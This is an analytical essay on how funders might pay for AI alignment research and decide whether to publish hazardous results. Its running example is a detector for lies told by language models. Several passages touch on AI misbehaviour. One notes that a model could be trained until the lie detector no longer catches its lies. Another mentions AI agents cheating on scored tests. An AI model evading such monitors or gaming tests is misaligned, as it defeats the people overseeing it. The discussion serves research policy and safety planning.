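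Publishing the dataset could even help the contractor meet a deadline. Working alone, it has a 75 percent chance of finishing within two years. If it publishes, and an equally good outside group then works on the detector and publishes any success, the chance that a detector exists in time rises to 91 percent. The contractor benefits only if it is allowed to deliver someone else's detector, and a funder might not want to pay $5 million for that.

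Now suppose the funder signs separate contracts with two equal teams and pays each for its own detector. Each team spends $50,000 a month and needs six months on average to finish the dataset, but the faster of the two needs only three on average. If the first team to finish always shares its dataset, each team saves an average of three months, or $150,000. But sharing helps only the other team, so if documenting the dataset costs $20,000, neither team will do it unless it expects something in return.

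The funder can solve this problem by paying the team slightly more than $20,000 to document and release the dataset. Under the split prize described earlier, the same release cost more than $920,000, because the team was giving up a lead as well as some time. DSIT's Alignment Project agreement already counts publishing and publicising research results as an eligible cost. Without such a payment, the two contractors might swap datasets privately. They would still save the $150,000 each, but nobody else would see the data.

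A funder could also pay every team when any of them succeeds. Each team would then have a reason to share the dataset, because withholding it would delay the team's own payment, but also a reason to let the others do the work. Suppose the dataset is public and the teams will split $5 million equally if anyone builds a detector within a year. With two teams, each does best to work for practically the whole year, but with three, a team that expects the other two to work throughout does best to wait almost seven months and work for the last five. If all three reason this way, the detector will take longer to build.

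Bonatti and Hörner found similar delays in a model of teams pursuing a single breakthrough, as Green and Taylor recount in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress* (2016). Deadlines reduced the delays but sometimes ended a project that was still worth pursuing. The funder could instead reward each team's contribution to the shared result, but then the teams would compete for credit again.

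### Why the funder learns more than the public

To agree on a price, the team has to explain to the funder what it plans to do and what might go wrong. The funder then receives test scores and milestone reports, and may have the right to inspect the data behind them. It can learn far more about one project this way than from a prize contest. Neither party has to share any of this with other researchers, because the contract is complete once the funder has measured the result and paid.

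Careful measurement can make the project even less open. If the team could see the test conversations, it could train its detector on them, so the funder has to keep them private. A funder who wants to reuse the test may keep it private for years. Outsiders would then be unable to notice that the labellers had marked hedged answers as deceptive. Publishing each test after the final payment would let them check the labels, but the funder would need a new test for the next contract.

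### Progress that only the team can see

A funder may be unable to judge a dataset until someone has trained a detector on it. Green and Taylor study contracts for projects like this. In their model, a funder pays a team's running costs through two stages, and the team can either work or divert the money to something it prefers. Only the team knows when it has completed the first stage, but everyone can see when it completes the second.

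With a single deadline, a team that still has no dataset near the end will stop trying. Its chance of completing both stages shrinks in proportion to the square of the time left, while the benefit of diverting the money shrinks only in proportion to the time left. If the funder threatens to dismiss any team that hasn't reported a dataset, the team will falsely report one.

Green and Taylor's solution is a soft deadline. If the team hasn't finished the project by then, the funder asks whether it has completed the first stage. If the team says yes, it gets a fairly short final deadline. Otherwise it goes on probation, during which the funder keeps paying but may cancel the project at any moment, with a constant probability each month. Probation lasts until the team reports that it has completed the first stage, and it then gets the same final deadline.

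If a team makes no progress, its probation lasts, on average, exactly as long as the time allowed by the final deadline. A team without a dataset could therefore divert the same amount of money whether it lied or told the truth, so it gains nothing by lying. A team with a dataset prefers the fixed deadline because it has a good chance of finishing and doesn't want to risk cancellation.

Suppose each stage takes nine months on average and the work costs $50,000 a month. The detector is worth $5 million to the funder, and each month of diverted funding is worth $20,000 to the team. Under Green and Taylor's equations, the soft deadline falls at about 31 months, and the team then has just under 12 more to finish. A team that works steadily has an 86 percent chance of completing both stages before the funder asks for any report.

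Those deadlines suit projects that everyone knows are possible. An alignment funder usually doesn't know whether a project is possible, and early reports could save it from paying for 31 months of hopeless work.

The funder needs probation only because it can't check the team's claims. If the team had to release its labelled conversations, other groups could train small detectors on them and see whether the detectors worked. Even a funder that cared only about the finished detector would therefore have some reason to require publication. But showing the dataset to one trusted tester in confidence might serve the funder just as well.

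Green and Taylor also find that the funder benefits if filing a progress report takes the team a little effort. The effort makes lying less attractive, and a team that finishes early avoids it. This is especially true if a false report takes more effort than a true one, as it would if the report had to include a usable dataset.

### When the team improves only the score

A funder who can measure the result still has to worry about what the measure leaves out. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider workers who divide their attention among several tasks, only some of which their employer can measure. One of their examples is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics of such schemes expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills on the test.

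Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage, even if the employer has a good measure of one task and the worker responds strongly to incentives. The harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be for any other task that competes for the same time. A fixed wage works only if people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which seems likely for most alignment researchers.

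If the contract pays $100,000 per percentage point, a researcher who spends a month adapting the detector to quirks of the test might gain two points and earn the team $200,000, while a month spent trying the detector on a new model or writing up a failed approach would earn nothing. If the team checks the labels and discovers that its detector scores well partly because it recognises hedging, reporting the mistake would lower both the score and the payment.

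A decision about how to spend a month is enough to do that, without any cheating. Cheating is also a risk, particularly if AI agents do the work, as Chen and colleagues found. On a test with 500 lies, chance would also typically shift the measured score of a detector that misses a tenth of all lies by about 1.3 points, worth roughly $130,000 under this contract.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest giving easily measured tasks and hard-to-measure tasks to different people. A funder could pay one team to build the detector, based on the detector's score, and pay another a fixed salary to label conversations, look for flaws in the test and publish failed approaches. The salaried team would lose nothing by exposing the mislabelled answers. The funder could also hold back part of the first team's payment until the detector passes a test on models created after the contract was signed.

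### Failed approaches and late reports

*Setbacks, Shutdowns, and Overruns* (Feng, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) studies projects that run into unexpected setbacks. A contractor who has not been working can invent a setback to explain the delay, or hold back news of a real one until it needs an excuse. The best contract for the sponsor uses a soft deadline and a bonus for early delivery to encourage work and honest reports. If a setback comes late in the project, the sponsor randomly either cancels the project or grants the shortest extension that would still allow the contractor to finish.

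The lie-detector team might therefore delay telling its funder about its three-month dead end, or claim that it took five months. To discourage this, the funder could grant extra time only if the team publishes its code and results from the failed approach. An invented failure would be harder to document than a real one, and other groups could avoid repeating real failures. An honest contractor would lose little by publishing, apart from the time spent on the write-up, because rivals cannot take its payment.

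It is harder to pay for the discovery that a project is impossible. Suppose the team finds convincing evidence that no classifier of this kind can catch most lies in large models. That could save other groups years of work, but under a contract that pays by score, the team would be paid as if it had failed completely. The funder could promise a separate payment for such evidence, but would need experts to judge whether the approach was impossible or the team had just failed to make it work.

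### How current alignment grants compare

The two largest recent programmes with published payment terms attach conditions to some of their money, but neither pays for measured improvements in alignment.

| Funding | What triggers payment | If the research fails |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project grants on DSIT's terms | Completed work, proof of costs and milestone reports | The team can still recover its costs, but a review may end funding or seek a refund |
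| Resolution's first $108 million | No announced conditions | No announced penalty |
| Resolution's other $52 million | Hiring success and need for computing | Resolution can still qualify |
| A lie-detector contract paid by score | A better score on the agreed test | The team receives nothing for the score |

UK AISI pays Alignment Project grants monthly in arrears, after it receives milestone-based reports. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) allows one advance payment in exceptional cases and distinguishes these grants from both gifts and contracts. Under DSIT's agreement, a team must do the work and pay for it before claiming its eligible costs. A team that builds a better detector than promised earns no more on that claim, although DSIT can increase or reduce a grant after a review.

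Paying in arrears can exclude teams with little money of their own. UK AISI's separate Challenge Fund originally paid only when a project was complete. It changed to monthly payments in 2025 after feedback from applicants, partly to help smaller organisations with cash flow, according to the institute's *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*.

Since the Alignment Project pays for work as teams complete it, a grantee has less reason than a contractor to hide a disappointing result, but still has some. DSIT requires grantees to immediately report any delay that threatens the project. If a team can't finish, the AI Security Institute's guidance allows the funder to end the grant or request a partial refund unless there are valid reasons. A funder who wanted to hear bad news early could state in advance that failure after a fair test counts as a valid reason.

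Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is much larger. Resolution, formerly called Sequent, is a nonprofit alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. It was founded in June 2026, a month before Pirate Wires published *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026). Resolution says in *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* that $52 million of the total depends on hiring success and computing needs. Coefficient Giving states only the total in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, where it calls the grant its largest for AI safety. Neither announcement sets out publication terms.

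Almost a third of the grant is tied to staff and computing, which are inputs to research. This protects Coefficient Giving from paying for growth that doesn't happen, but it doesn't reward Resolution for solving anything. That may be sensible for a new organisation whose results nobody can specify yet. Resolution's stated aims include finding obstacles that show why alignment is hard, and a contract that paid only for progress would discourage that work.

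Tying funding to inputs can distort effort too. If hiring releases more money, an organisation may recruit too fast or draw researchers away from good work elsewhere. Coefficient Giving can limit this by judging the quality of the new staff as well as their number. The hiring condition does not directly affect whether Resolution publishes, though publishing may make it easier to recruit researchers who want public credit.

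### Putting prices on safety outcomes

A 2026 proposal would have the OpenAI Foundation pay for outcomes on a far larger scale. The foundation would first spend a few million dollars choosing which outcomes to pay for. Contests would produce a long list of ideas, AI safety experts would put a value on each, and lawyers, economists and forecasters would work out which ones a contract or prize could cover. As an illustration, the proposal sets a price of $1.2 billion for a precisely defined form of automated circuit tracing, a technique for following how a model computes its answers. Investors would finance promising teams in exchange for equity, hoping to share the payout.

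The proposal also suggests paying for a cheap security measure that reduces the risk of someone stealing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Independent forecasters would estimate the reduction, so the foundation could pay for an outcome that no test can measure directly. But the forecasters would rely partly on evidence from the team, which would have a reason to show them its successes and leave out its failures. They would therefore need access to the full record.

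According to the proposal, teams will pursue whatever the foundation specifies, and a poor specification can be damaging. Its example is an XPRIZE contest in which the organisers changed the rules partway through and many teams dropped out. Several remaining teams met the objective criteria, but the judges rejected them on subjective grounds and nobody won the grand prize.

One reader objected that many technical alignment problems are poorly specified and have no robust metric for grading solutions. Where a good metric exists, AI researchers may already be able to make progress on it. The reply was that formal verification, which proves mathematically that a system has certain properties, could provide clear targets, and that trusted judges could apply looser criteria elsewhere. Another point in the reply was that AI systems do worst when the goal is explicit but nobody knows how to reach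 it.

The objection is persuasive for broad goals, such as making a model honest, but weaker for narrow ones, such as finding faults that an independent tester has planted. For narrow goals, though, AI agents make it difficult to set a fair price. Running five agents continuously for a week would cost about $18,000 at $22 per agent-hour, Anthropic's estimate for its earlier experiment. If that were enough to meet a target that paid $5 million, the contractor would have a strong reason to keep its method private until it had negotiated the price of the next contract.

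## When publishing an alignment result could do harm

A contractor that hides its method to protect the price of its next contract leaves other researchers worse off. But if the method would also help someone train a more deceptive model, hiding it may be right. Funders therefore need a way to decide which results are too dangerous to publish, and a way to credit the teams that produced them.

*Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011), defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm." Detailed data, such as a list of successful lies, can be hazardous, but a well-prepared reader may need only the general idea or the knowledge that something is possible. Even discussing published facts can add to the danger, because an adversary has many ways to do harm and limited time to compare them. Bostrom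 also warns that clumsy attempts to suppress information often backfire, since they show an adversary which ideas are worth pursuing.

### How an alignment result can do harm

Some alignment results also help companies build more powerful AI, an effect called capability spillover. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to steer a model's training, began largely as alignment research and later helped make chatbots useful enough to sell. Publishing such a result is harmful if it speeds up AI development more than it improves safety.

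Other results help people defeat a safeguard. Anyone with a copy of the lie detector could train a model until the detector no longer catches its lies. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, describe a similar problem with Grover, a University of Washington model that could both write fake news and detect it. When the Grover researchers used the detector to filter the model's articles, those that got through were harder to detect, unless the researchers retrained the detector on many of them.

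A team should decide what to hold back based on which harm it fears. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, a new insight is most useful to skilled groups that could not quite have reached it themselves, code is more useful to less skilled groups, and a trained model is more useful to those who can't afford the training. If a team publishes its paper but worries about spillover to AI companies, keeping the code private achieves little, because the companies can write their own. Withholding the code could still greatly slow an amateur who wants to evade the detector.

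### The case for publishing as an inequality

Publication brings a result forward for everyone who would otherwise have had to find it themselves. Its benefits and harms therefore count only until the people concerned would have rediscovered the result. A team should publish if

B × t(safety) > M × t(misuse) + C × t(development).

Here B is the monthly value of other safety researchers having the result, M is the monthly harm from misuse, and C is the monthly harm from faster development. Each t is how many months sooner the corresponding group gets the result because of publication.

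Suppose the lie-detector team is deciding whether to publish its labelled conversations. All the figures in the table are assumptions.

| Who gets the dataset early | Months gained | Effect per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other safety researchers | 6 | $300,000 benefit | $1.8 million benefit |
| People training deceptive models | 18 | $50,000 harm | $0.9 million harm |
| Companies building more capable models | 3 | $100,000 harm | $0.3 million harm |

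The benefit exceeds the harm by $600,000, so the team should publish. If misuse did $100,000 of harm a month instead, the total harm would be $2.1 million and the team should withhold the dataset. Publication saves the most time for people who want to misuse the dataset, because they are the least able to build it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this the "Goldilocks zone", in which people have enough skill to apply a result but not enough to discover it.

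The team might object that another safety group will publish a similar dataset in six months anyway. Misusers would gain only 6 months instead of 18, and even at $100,000 a month the harm would be $0.9 million, which again favors publishing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this argument because if every group reasons that another will soon publish, every dangerous result comes out. They want researchers to ask what decision they would like the whole field to make and, when estimating what misusers would learn anyway, to count only what misusers could find for themselves or get from one another.

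This advice is hard for one team to follow, because if a rival publishes the same result a month later, the team that withheld it has lost the credit without protecting anyone. A funder can apply the advice more easily by writing the same rule into many grants.

The team could also publish its labelling instructions and the failed approach, but give the conversations only to groups that a reviewer has checked. If this keeps 80 percent of the benefit, cuts misuse by 90 percent and leaves the spillover unchanged, the net value is $1.05 million, compared with $600,000 for full publication. At the higher misuse rate, restricted sharing is still worth $960,000, while full publication does more harm than good.

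### Arguments over openness

Six years later, in the abstract of *Strategic implications of openness in AI development*, Bostrom (2017) wrote that openness about safety measures and developers' goals is plausibly good for both present and future generations. However, openness about source code, science and possibly capability could lead to "a tightening of the competitive situation" when advanced AI arrives. The winner of the race to build it might then be unable to use any safety method that causes delay or reduces performance.

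This favours publishing alignment research as long as it counts as a safety measure. But an explanation of why a classifier fails on large models is also science, and a company may learn from it how to build a better model.

Shevlane and Dafoe examine an argument for openness that many AI researchers borrowed from computer security, where people usually publish a software flaw once its maker has had time to fix it. Attackers could probably have found the flaw anyway, a fix often takes only weeks, and automatic updates can deliver it to everyone. When OpenAI released its GPT-2 language model in stages in 2019 over concerns about misuse, critics used this reasoning to argue for full release. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced and published a version of the model to show that partial release was futile.

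The comparison doesn't hold when a flaw is hard to fix. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a company's chief executive over the phone. People recognise each other by voice, and no software update can change that. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from an ordinary one, and the only complete fix was to replace the locks. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that a significant fraction of AI publications help misuse more than they help defence. Their analysis leaves out the other benefits of publication, such as faster science and the ability of outsiders to hold laboratories to account.

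Alignment results are in between. If the lie-detector team finds that a training method makes models deceptive, a company can retrain the models it runs on its own servers, much as a software maker issues an update. But nobody can recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded. Publication is also less useful when defenders could have found the problem themselves, and large AI companies have more researchers than almost anyone who would misuse a result. A private warning to the companies might therefore protect people almost as well as publication, but it wouldn't help academics who want to build on the finding.

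Interpretability researchers also debated whether to publish. In 2022, researchers designing H3, a new language-model architecture, tested their ideas on tasks based partly on "induction heads", a mechanism that interpretability researchers had found inside existing models. Nate Soares, then head of MIRI, argued in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023) that interpretability researchers should stop publishing once their understanding could significantly advance capabilities. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan found no general answer in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They recommended sharing work with high potential to advance capabilities with a few trusted people first, and publishing the rest widely.

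Hobbhahn and Chan's advice fits the inequality better, because two interpretability results can differ greatly in how much they help developers. H3 shows that spillover happens, but one architecture is weak evidence of how much faster development became. A funder who treated all interpretability work as hazardous would lose the benefits of many harmless results.

### Two secrecy policies

MIRI had already tried keeping its research private by default. In November 2018 it announced that it would publish a new result only after deciding that publication would help. It feared that a deeper understanding of AI could speed up development, and it wanted its staff to explore ideas without first checking whether each was safe to share. In December 2020 it reported that the research had made too little progress and that it was changing course. By early 2024 it had made policy and public communication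 its priorities.

If the private research led nowhere, keeping it secret probably prevented little harm, and other groups may have repeated the same failures. But MIRI could not have known in 2018 whether the research would lead anywhere. The policy's weakness was that it applied to everything by default, including dead ends that were unlikely to help anyone build a dangerous system.

The London company Conjecture published a more graduated policy in July 2022. It classed projects as secret, private or public, and limited who could discuss each. Conjecture still published some work early. That December, its researchers posted an interim report on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into more understandable parts. Other groups, including Anthropic, published larger studies using the technique in 2023. By then Conjecture had shifted its research toward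 building AI systems that reason in ways people can follow.

Conjecture's interim report is the better precedent for a funder because it shows that a group can restrict some projects and still share early results from others. Outsiders can't judge how much harm MIRI's or Conjecture's policy prevented, because the evidence is in the results they kept private.

### What publication does to a race between companies

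The argument so far assumes that spillover speeds up development. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, finds a case where publishing capability results slows it down. In Gan's model, three companies each choose how much computing power to devote to making AI more capable. They are racing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Arriving early improves a company's chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe caused by any company destroys the value of all three.

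Gan calculates how much safer another month of delay must make the world before a company will accept it. A company acting alone requires cumulative hazard, a measure of danger added up over time, to fall by 8.3 percentage points. The contest for the prize accounts for 7.5 of those points. Another 0.5 arises because the company counts only a third of the danger its own research adds, and 0.25 because it prefers earlier profits. If the three companies had to adopt the same pace, they would require a reduction of only 0.25 points, because none could gain a lead and they would count all the danger.

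Under Gan's assumptions, racing companies finish in 18 months with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, while companies that coordinate their pace finish in 69 months with a 6 percent chance. If every company immediately published all its capability findings, they would slow to the coordinated pace without agreeing to. Each company's research would advance its rivals as much as itself, so it would gain no advantage by hurrying.

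In the two-stage project, by contrast, sharing speeds up the work. The results differ because the teams in that project always work at full speed, whereas Gan's companies choose how hard to work and push mainly to get ahead. Gan's result also conflicts less with Bostrom's warning than it first appears to. Bostrom worries about openness that brings competitors closer together but leaves them something to win. Gan's companies publish everything immediately, so they have no lead to compete for. If they delayed publication or kept some research private, some of the competition would return. Gan also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the published findings too.

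Publishing safety findings is different, and Gan warns against treating the two alike. In the paper's closest calculation, safety research becomes 25 percent more productive for every company, as it might if better methods were shared. If no company changed speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 percent. But companies feel safer and race faster, raising capability research from 50 to 61 percent of their computing, so the chance falls only to 66 percent. Across the improvements Gan tests, the faster race cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction in risk.

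Most of the gain remains, so this is a reason to discount the benefit of publishing a safety result but not to ignore it. In the dataset example, losing the same fraction would reduce the $1.8 million benefit to between $1.19 million and $1.33 million. The harm is $1.2 million, so the benefit and harm of publishing would be nearly equal.

None of these percentages is an estimate of real risk. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumes a growth rate for computing. He then sets the importance of the contest so that companies spend half their computing on capability research. If the period is shorter than about 13 months, or the chance of catastrophe is below about 12 percent, no level of importance produces that split. The mechanism is more believable than the numbers. A company that can't keep a lead has less reason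 to hurry, and safer technology can encourage people to take more risk with it.

Companies could also disclose how capable their models are without disclosing how they built them. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that may restrain themselves because each fears a shared disaster. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when a firm can hide its progress for longer, because the firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds. A funder worried about spillover could therefore pay evaluators to publish what unreleased models can do, if the companies give the evaluators access.

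### When several teams have the same result

A team deciding alone may publish a result that most of its peers would have withheld. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). When any one of several people can take an action that affects everyone, the most optimistic of them decides whether it happens.

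Suppose five teams have independently built the same dataset. Publishing it would do 1 unit of net harm, but each team's estimate of the net value includes an error with a standard deviation of 1. A team publishes if its estimate is above zero, which happens 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one team publishes is 58 percent, even though all of them are trying to do the right thing.

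Credit for being first makes this worse. If it is worth an extra half unit to each team, the chance that any one team publishes rises to 31 percent, and the chance that at least one does rises to 84 percent. The priority rule, which encourages sharing in a harmless race, therefore encourages the wrong team to share when the result is dangerous.

If the five teams agreed to publish only with a majority in favour, they would publish the harmful dataset just 3 percent of the time. They would still publish a result that would do 1 unit of good 97 percent of the time. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, since it would block that beneficial result in 58 percent of cases. But teams can vote only if they know that the others have the result, and a team that asks its rivals may reveal that it has succeeded. A funder who receives confidential reports from all five could compare their judgements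 without telling any of them about the others.

### When a hazard claim covers hoarding

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard is broad enough to include ordinary competition. His 2011 paper lists a "competitiveness hazard", the risk that information will make a competitor stronger. A team guarding its lead could truthfully call its dataset an information hazard even though the harm would be to the team itself, so a funder should ask who would be harmed. Bostrom also cautions that restrictions on information "have often served special interests", and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's argument that people with access to secrets gain status from them.

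A funder can't observe a team's motives for withholding a dataset, but it can make an offer that reveals them. It could give the team full credit for the dataset if the team lets a few vetted groups, including its main rival, use it in confidence. A team worried only about misuse would lose nothing by accepting, while a team protecting its lead would have to give up that lead.

In the two-stage project with a 30/70 split, even the second team should accept. If it has finished the dataset before its rival, accepting gets it 30 for the dataset and an even chance at the 70 for the detector, for an expected total of 65. If it refuses and gets no credit until it publishes, it can expect 56.7. When the team accepts, its rival gets the dataset whatever the team's motive, so the funder doesn't need to know that motive. If much less of the money were for the dataset, or the team had a product to protect,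 the team would refuse, and the funder would learn something about its reasons.

Another easy test is to ask for everything except the dangerous part. A team worried that its dataset of several thousand lies could be misused has no obvious reason to withhold the three-month dead end or the instructions it gave its labellers. If it wants to keep those private too, it probably has other reasons for secrecy.

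The offer doesn't work if the vetted rivals are the danger, as when a method would help AI companies build more capable systems. A reviewer with no stake in the race would then have to judge the claim. The funder could also ask the team to give up its head start, for example by agreeing not to collect the detector reward until other groups can use the dataset.

### Credit without publication

Galileo's anagram of 1610 established his priority while hiding his discovery, and researchers now have better ways to do this. Since the eighteenth century, the French Academy of Sciences has accepted sealed notes that discoverers can open later to prove when they had an idea. A funder could offer similar proof by holding a dated copy of a dataset.

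A cryptographic time-stamp lets a team prove that it had a dataset by a certain date without sharing the file. The team runs the dataset through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publishes only the string. Changing a single label would change the string completely, and nobody can practically reconstruct the dataset from it. When the team releases the file, anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result matches the published string.

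The time-stamp proves that the file existed, but not that the work in it was good. A team could also stamp ten contradictory predictions and later reveal only the correct one. A funder can prevent this by registering every stamp under the team's name and having a reviewer examine the file. If the content is short enough to guess, such as a yes-or-no finding, the team has to add random characters before stamping it, or a rival could stamp both answers and see which one matches.

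Paying for deposits alone would recreate the problem with private progress reports. If the team with the finished dataset could collect its 30 for a sealed deposit and keep its head start, its expected payoff would be 76.7, compared with 65 from sharing. Every team would have a reason to describe its dataset as dangerous. Funders should pay for a deposit only after a reviewer has accepted the hazard claim, and should also arrange confidential access for rivals wherever that is safe.

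Restricted sharing also has drawbacks. Each additional group that receives the result makes a leak more likely, and someone has to decide who qualifies. A reviewer who knows only established laboratories may exclude the outsider who would have spotted the mislabelled answers.

An embargo, meaning a delay with a fixed end date, is most useful when somebody will use the time to build a defence. Suppose misuse of the dataset would do $500,000 of harm a month until companies install a filter in three months. Immediate publication would bring $1.8 million in benefits and, including spillover, $1.8 million in harm. Waiting three months would halve the benefits but avoid all the harm, which makes it $900,000 better. If no filter is coming, waiting only postpones the misuse, and the benefit disappears before the harm does. A delay with no planned defence and no end date is therefore hard to distinguish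 from hoarding.

All the funding mechanisms can pay for some withheld results, but they differ in how easily.

| Mechanism | How it could pay | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | Treats an approved deposit or confidential access as a milestone | A government funder may have to release reports under freedom of information law |
| Outcome-contingent contract | Pays after a private test and sets a release date | The contractor may seek a longer embargo than the hazard justifies |
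| Retroactive prize | Judges work in confidence or after an embargo ends | Judges who search public posts won't find it |
| Inducement prize | Judges test entries privately and announce only the winner | The announcement shows others that the target is reachable |
| AMC | Subsidises a detector whose workings buyers can't see | It pays nothing for the dataset itself |

Grants and contracts are the most suitable for work that could be dangerous to publish, because the funder already knows the team and can discuss the hazard before the work starts. Delaney thinks public prizes fit sensitive areas poorly. A prize attracts people by publicising a problem, so adversaries also learn that someone thinks it is worth millions. If the prize requires the winner to publish, the funder can't pay for a dangerous result until it is safe to release.

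### The cryptography discoveries of 2026

Withholding a result delays its spread less when several groups can make the same discovery. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. In their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), the companies say they promptly reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and consulted officials on what to disclose and when. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries, and they say there is no immediate threat to the public.

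Neither company could have kept the weaknesses secret by staying silent, because the other had found them too. Laboratories abroad could also find them, since, as the statement notes, "American labs are not the only research labs." If five other laboratories would each take 20 months on average to find a weakness, and their chances are independent and constant over time, the first will find it after about 4 months on average. Theft could shorten that time. According to an Axios report that interstice (2026) copied to LessWrong under the title *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, American intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work. The report also says that Google had told the government about faster-than-expected progress in this area too, though to a lesser extent, and that the secret had held for months.

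Even a few months can be valuable when defenders know how to use them. Newer encryption standards without these weaknesses already exist, and both companies plan to finish moving their systems to them in the first half of 2027. Other organisations can make the same switch without knowing how the attacks work. Many alignment problems have no such replacement ready. If companies were warned that lie detectors fail on a new kind of model, they would know to stop relying on the detectors, but not what to use instead.

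The partial disclosure had drawbacks. The companies and the government did not name the affected standards, and *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no 'immediate threat'* (Johnson, 2026) describes an "information vacuum" that people filled with increasingly dire speculation, including fears that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable. Other researchers also learned from the announcement that there was something to find. The companies may have had little choice by then, because the National Security Agency (NSA) had issued a public warning three days earlier, which was sooner than the companies expected, according to the Axios report.

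Anthropic decided differently in July, when no deployed system was at risk. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) openly describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Publishing early let other cryptographers examine the attacks before anyone depended on HAWK. An alignment funder could likewise ask whether anyone currently relies on the safeguard that a result would defeat.

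The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, supports delaying disclosure while defenders prepare, but distinguishes this from slowing the research itself. She argues that cryptography is strong because people have spent decades openly trying to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay within a few AI laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on that. The government was apparently more cautious. According to the Axios report, it asked the laboratories to pause this line of work, and it is unclear whether all of them did.

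Because the companies withheld the dates, outsiders can't tell which was first. A time-stamp made at discovery would let each company prove its date later without revealing its method now. Without such evidence, a company that wanted credit for being first would have a reason to publish before its rival, which the government was trying to prevent.

### Antitrust limits on sharing between companies

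Companies that find the same dangerous result may need to discuss it with each other, but competition law makes them cautious. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the prospect of an antitrust investigation can deter useful safety cooperation even when it would be lawful. Anthropic asked American regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law permits. Until that year, regulators had joint guidelines recognising that some collaborations between competitors have benefits.

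The legal risk depends on what the companies share or agree to do. The forms of cooperation Felstead lists include reporting safety incidents to one another, testing each other's models and sharing alignment methods. Legal concerns arise when the information would also reveal a competitor's commercial plans, or when companies agree to restrict output, fix prices or divide up a market. Telling a rival that a lie detector fails on a certain kind of model is unlikely to raise these concerns. An agreement by several companies to delay their next models until someone repairs the detector is much more likely to, because it limits what customers can buy.

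Gan raises the same issue about a common speed limit. Under Justice Department guidance, authorities weigh the competitive effects of qualifying research ventures and standard-setting instead of prohibiting them outright. Gan thinks the model supports treating safety standards differently from price agreements, but says it doesn't prove that an antitrust exemption would be harmless. The question already applies to six AI and chip companies, which agreed in September 2026, in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, to meet regularly to set safety standards.

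An intermediary can reduce the need for direct contact between companies. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, announced an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. Felstead notes, however, that few details of how it works are public. In the cryptography case, the companies reported to the government, which could compare their findings without passing one company's methods to the other.

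Letting companies share results with each other would not by itself make research more open, because companies that pool their results have more to gain by hiding them from everyone else. If regulators create an exemption for safety cooperation, they could require companies that use it to give vetted outside researchers the same access. Philanthropic funders could pay for the vetting and secure computing, which a university group might not be able to afford.
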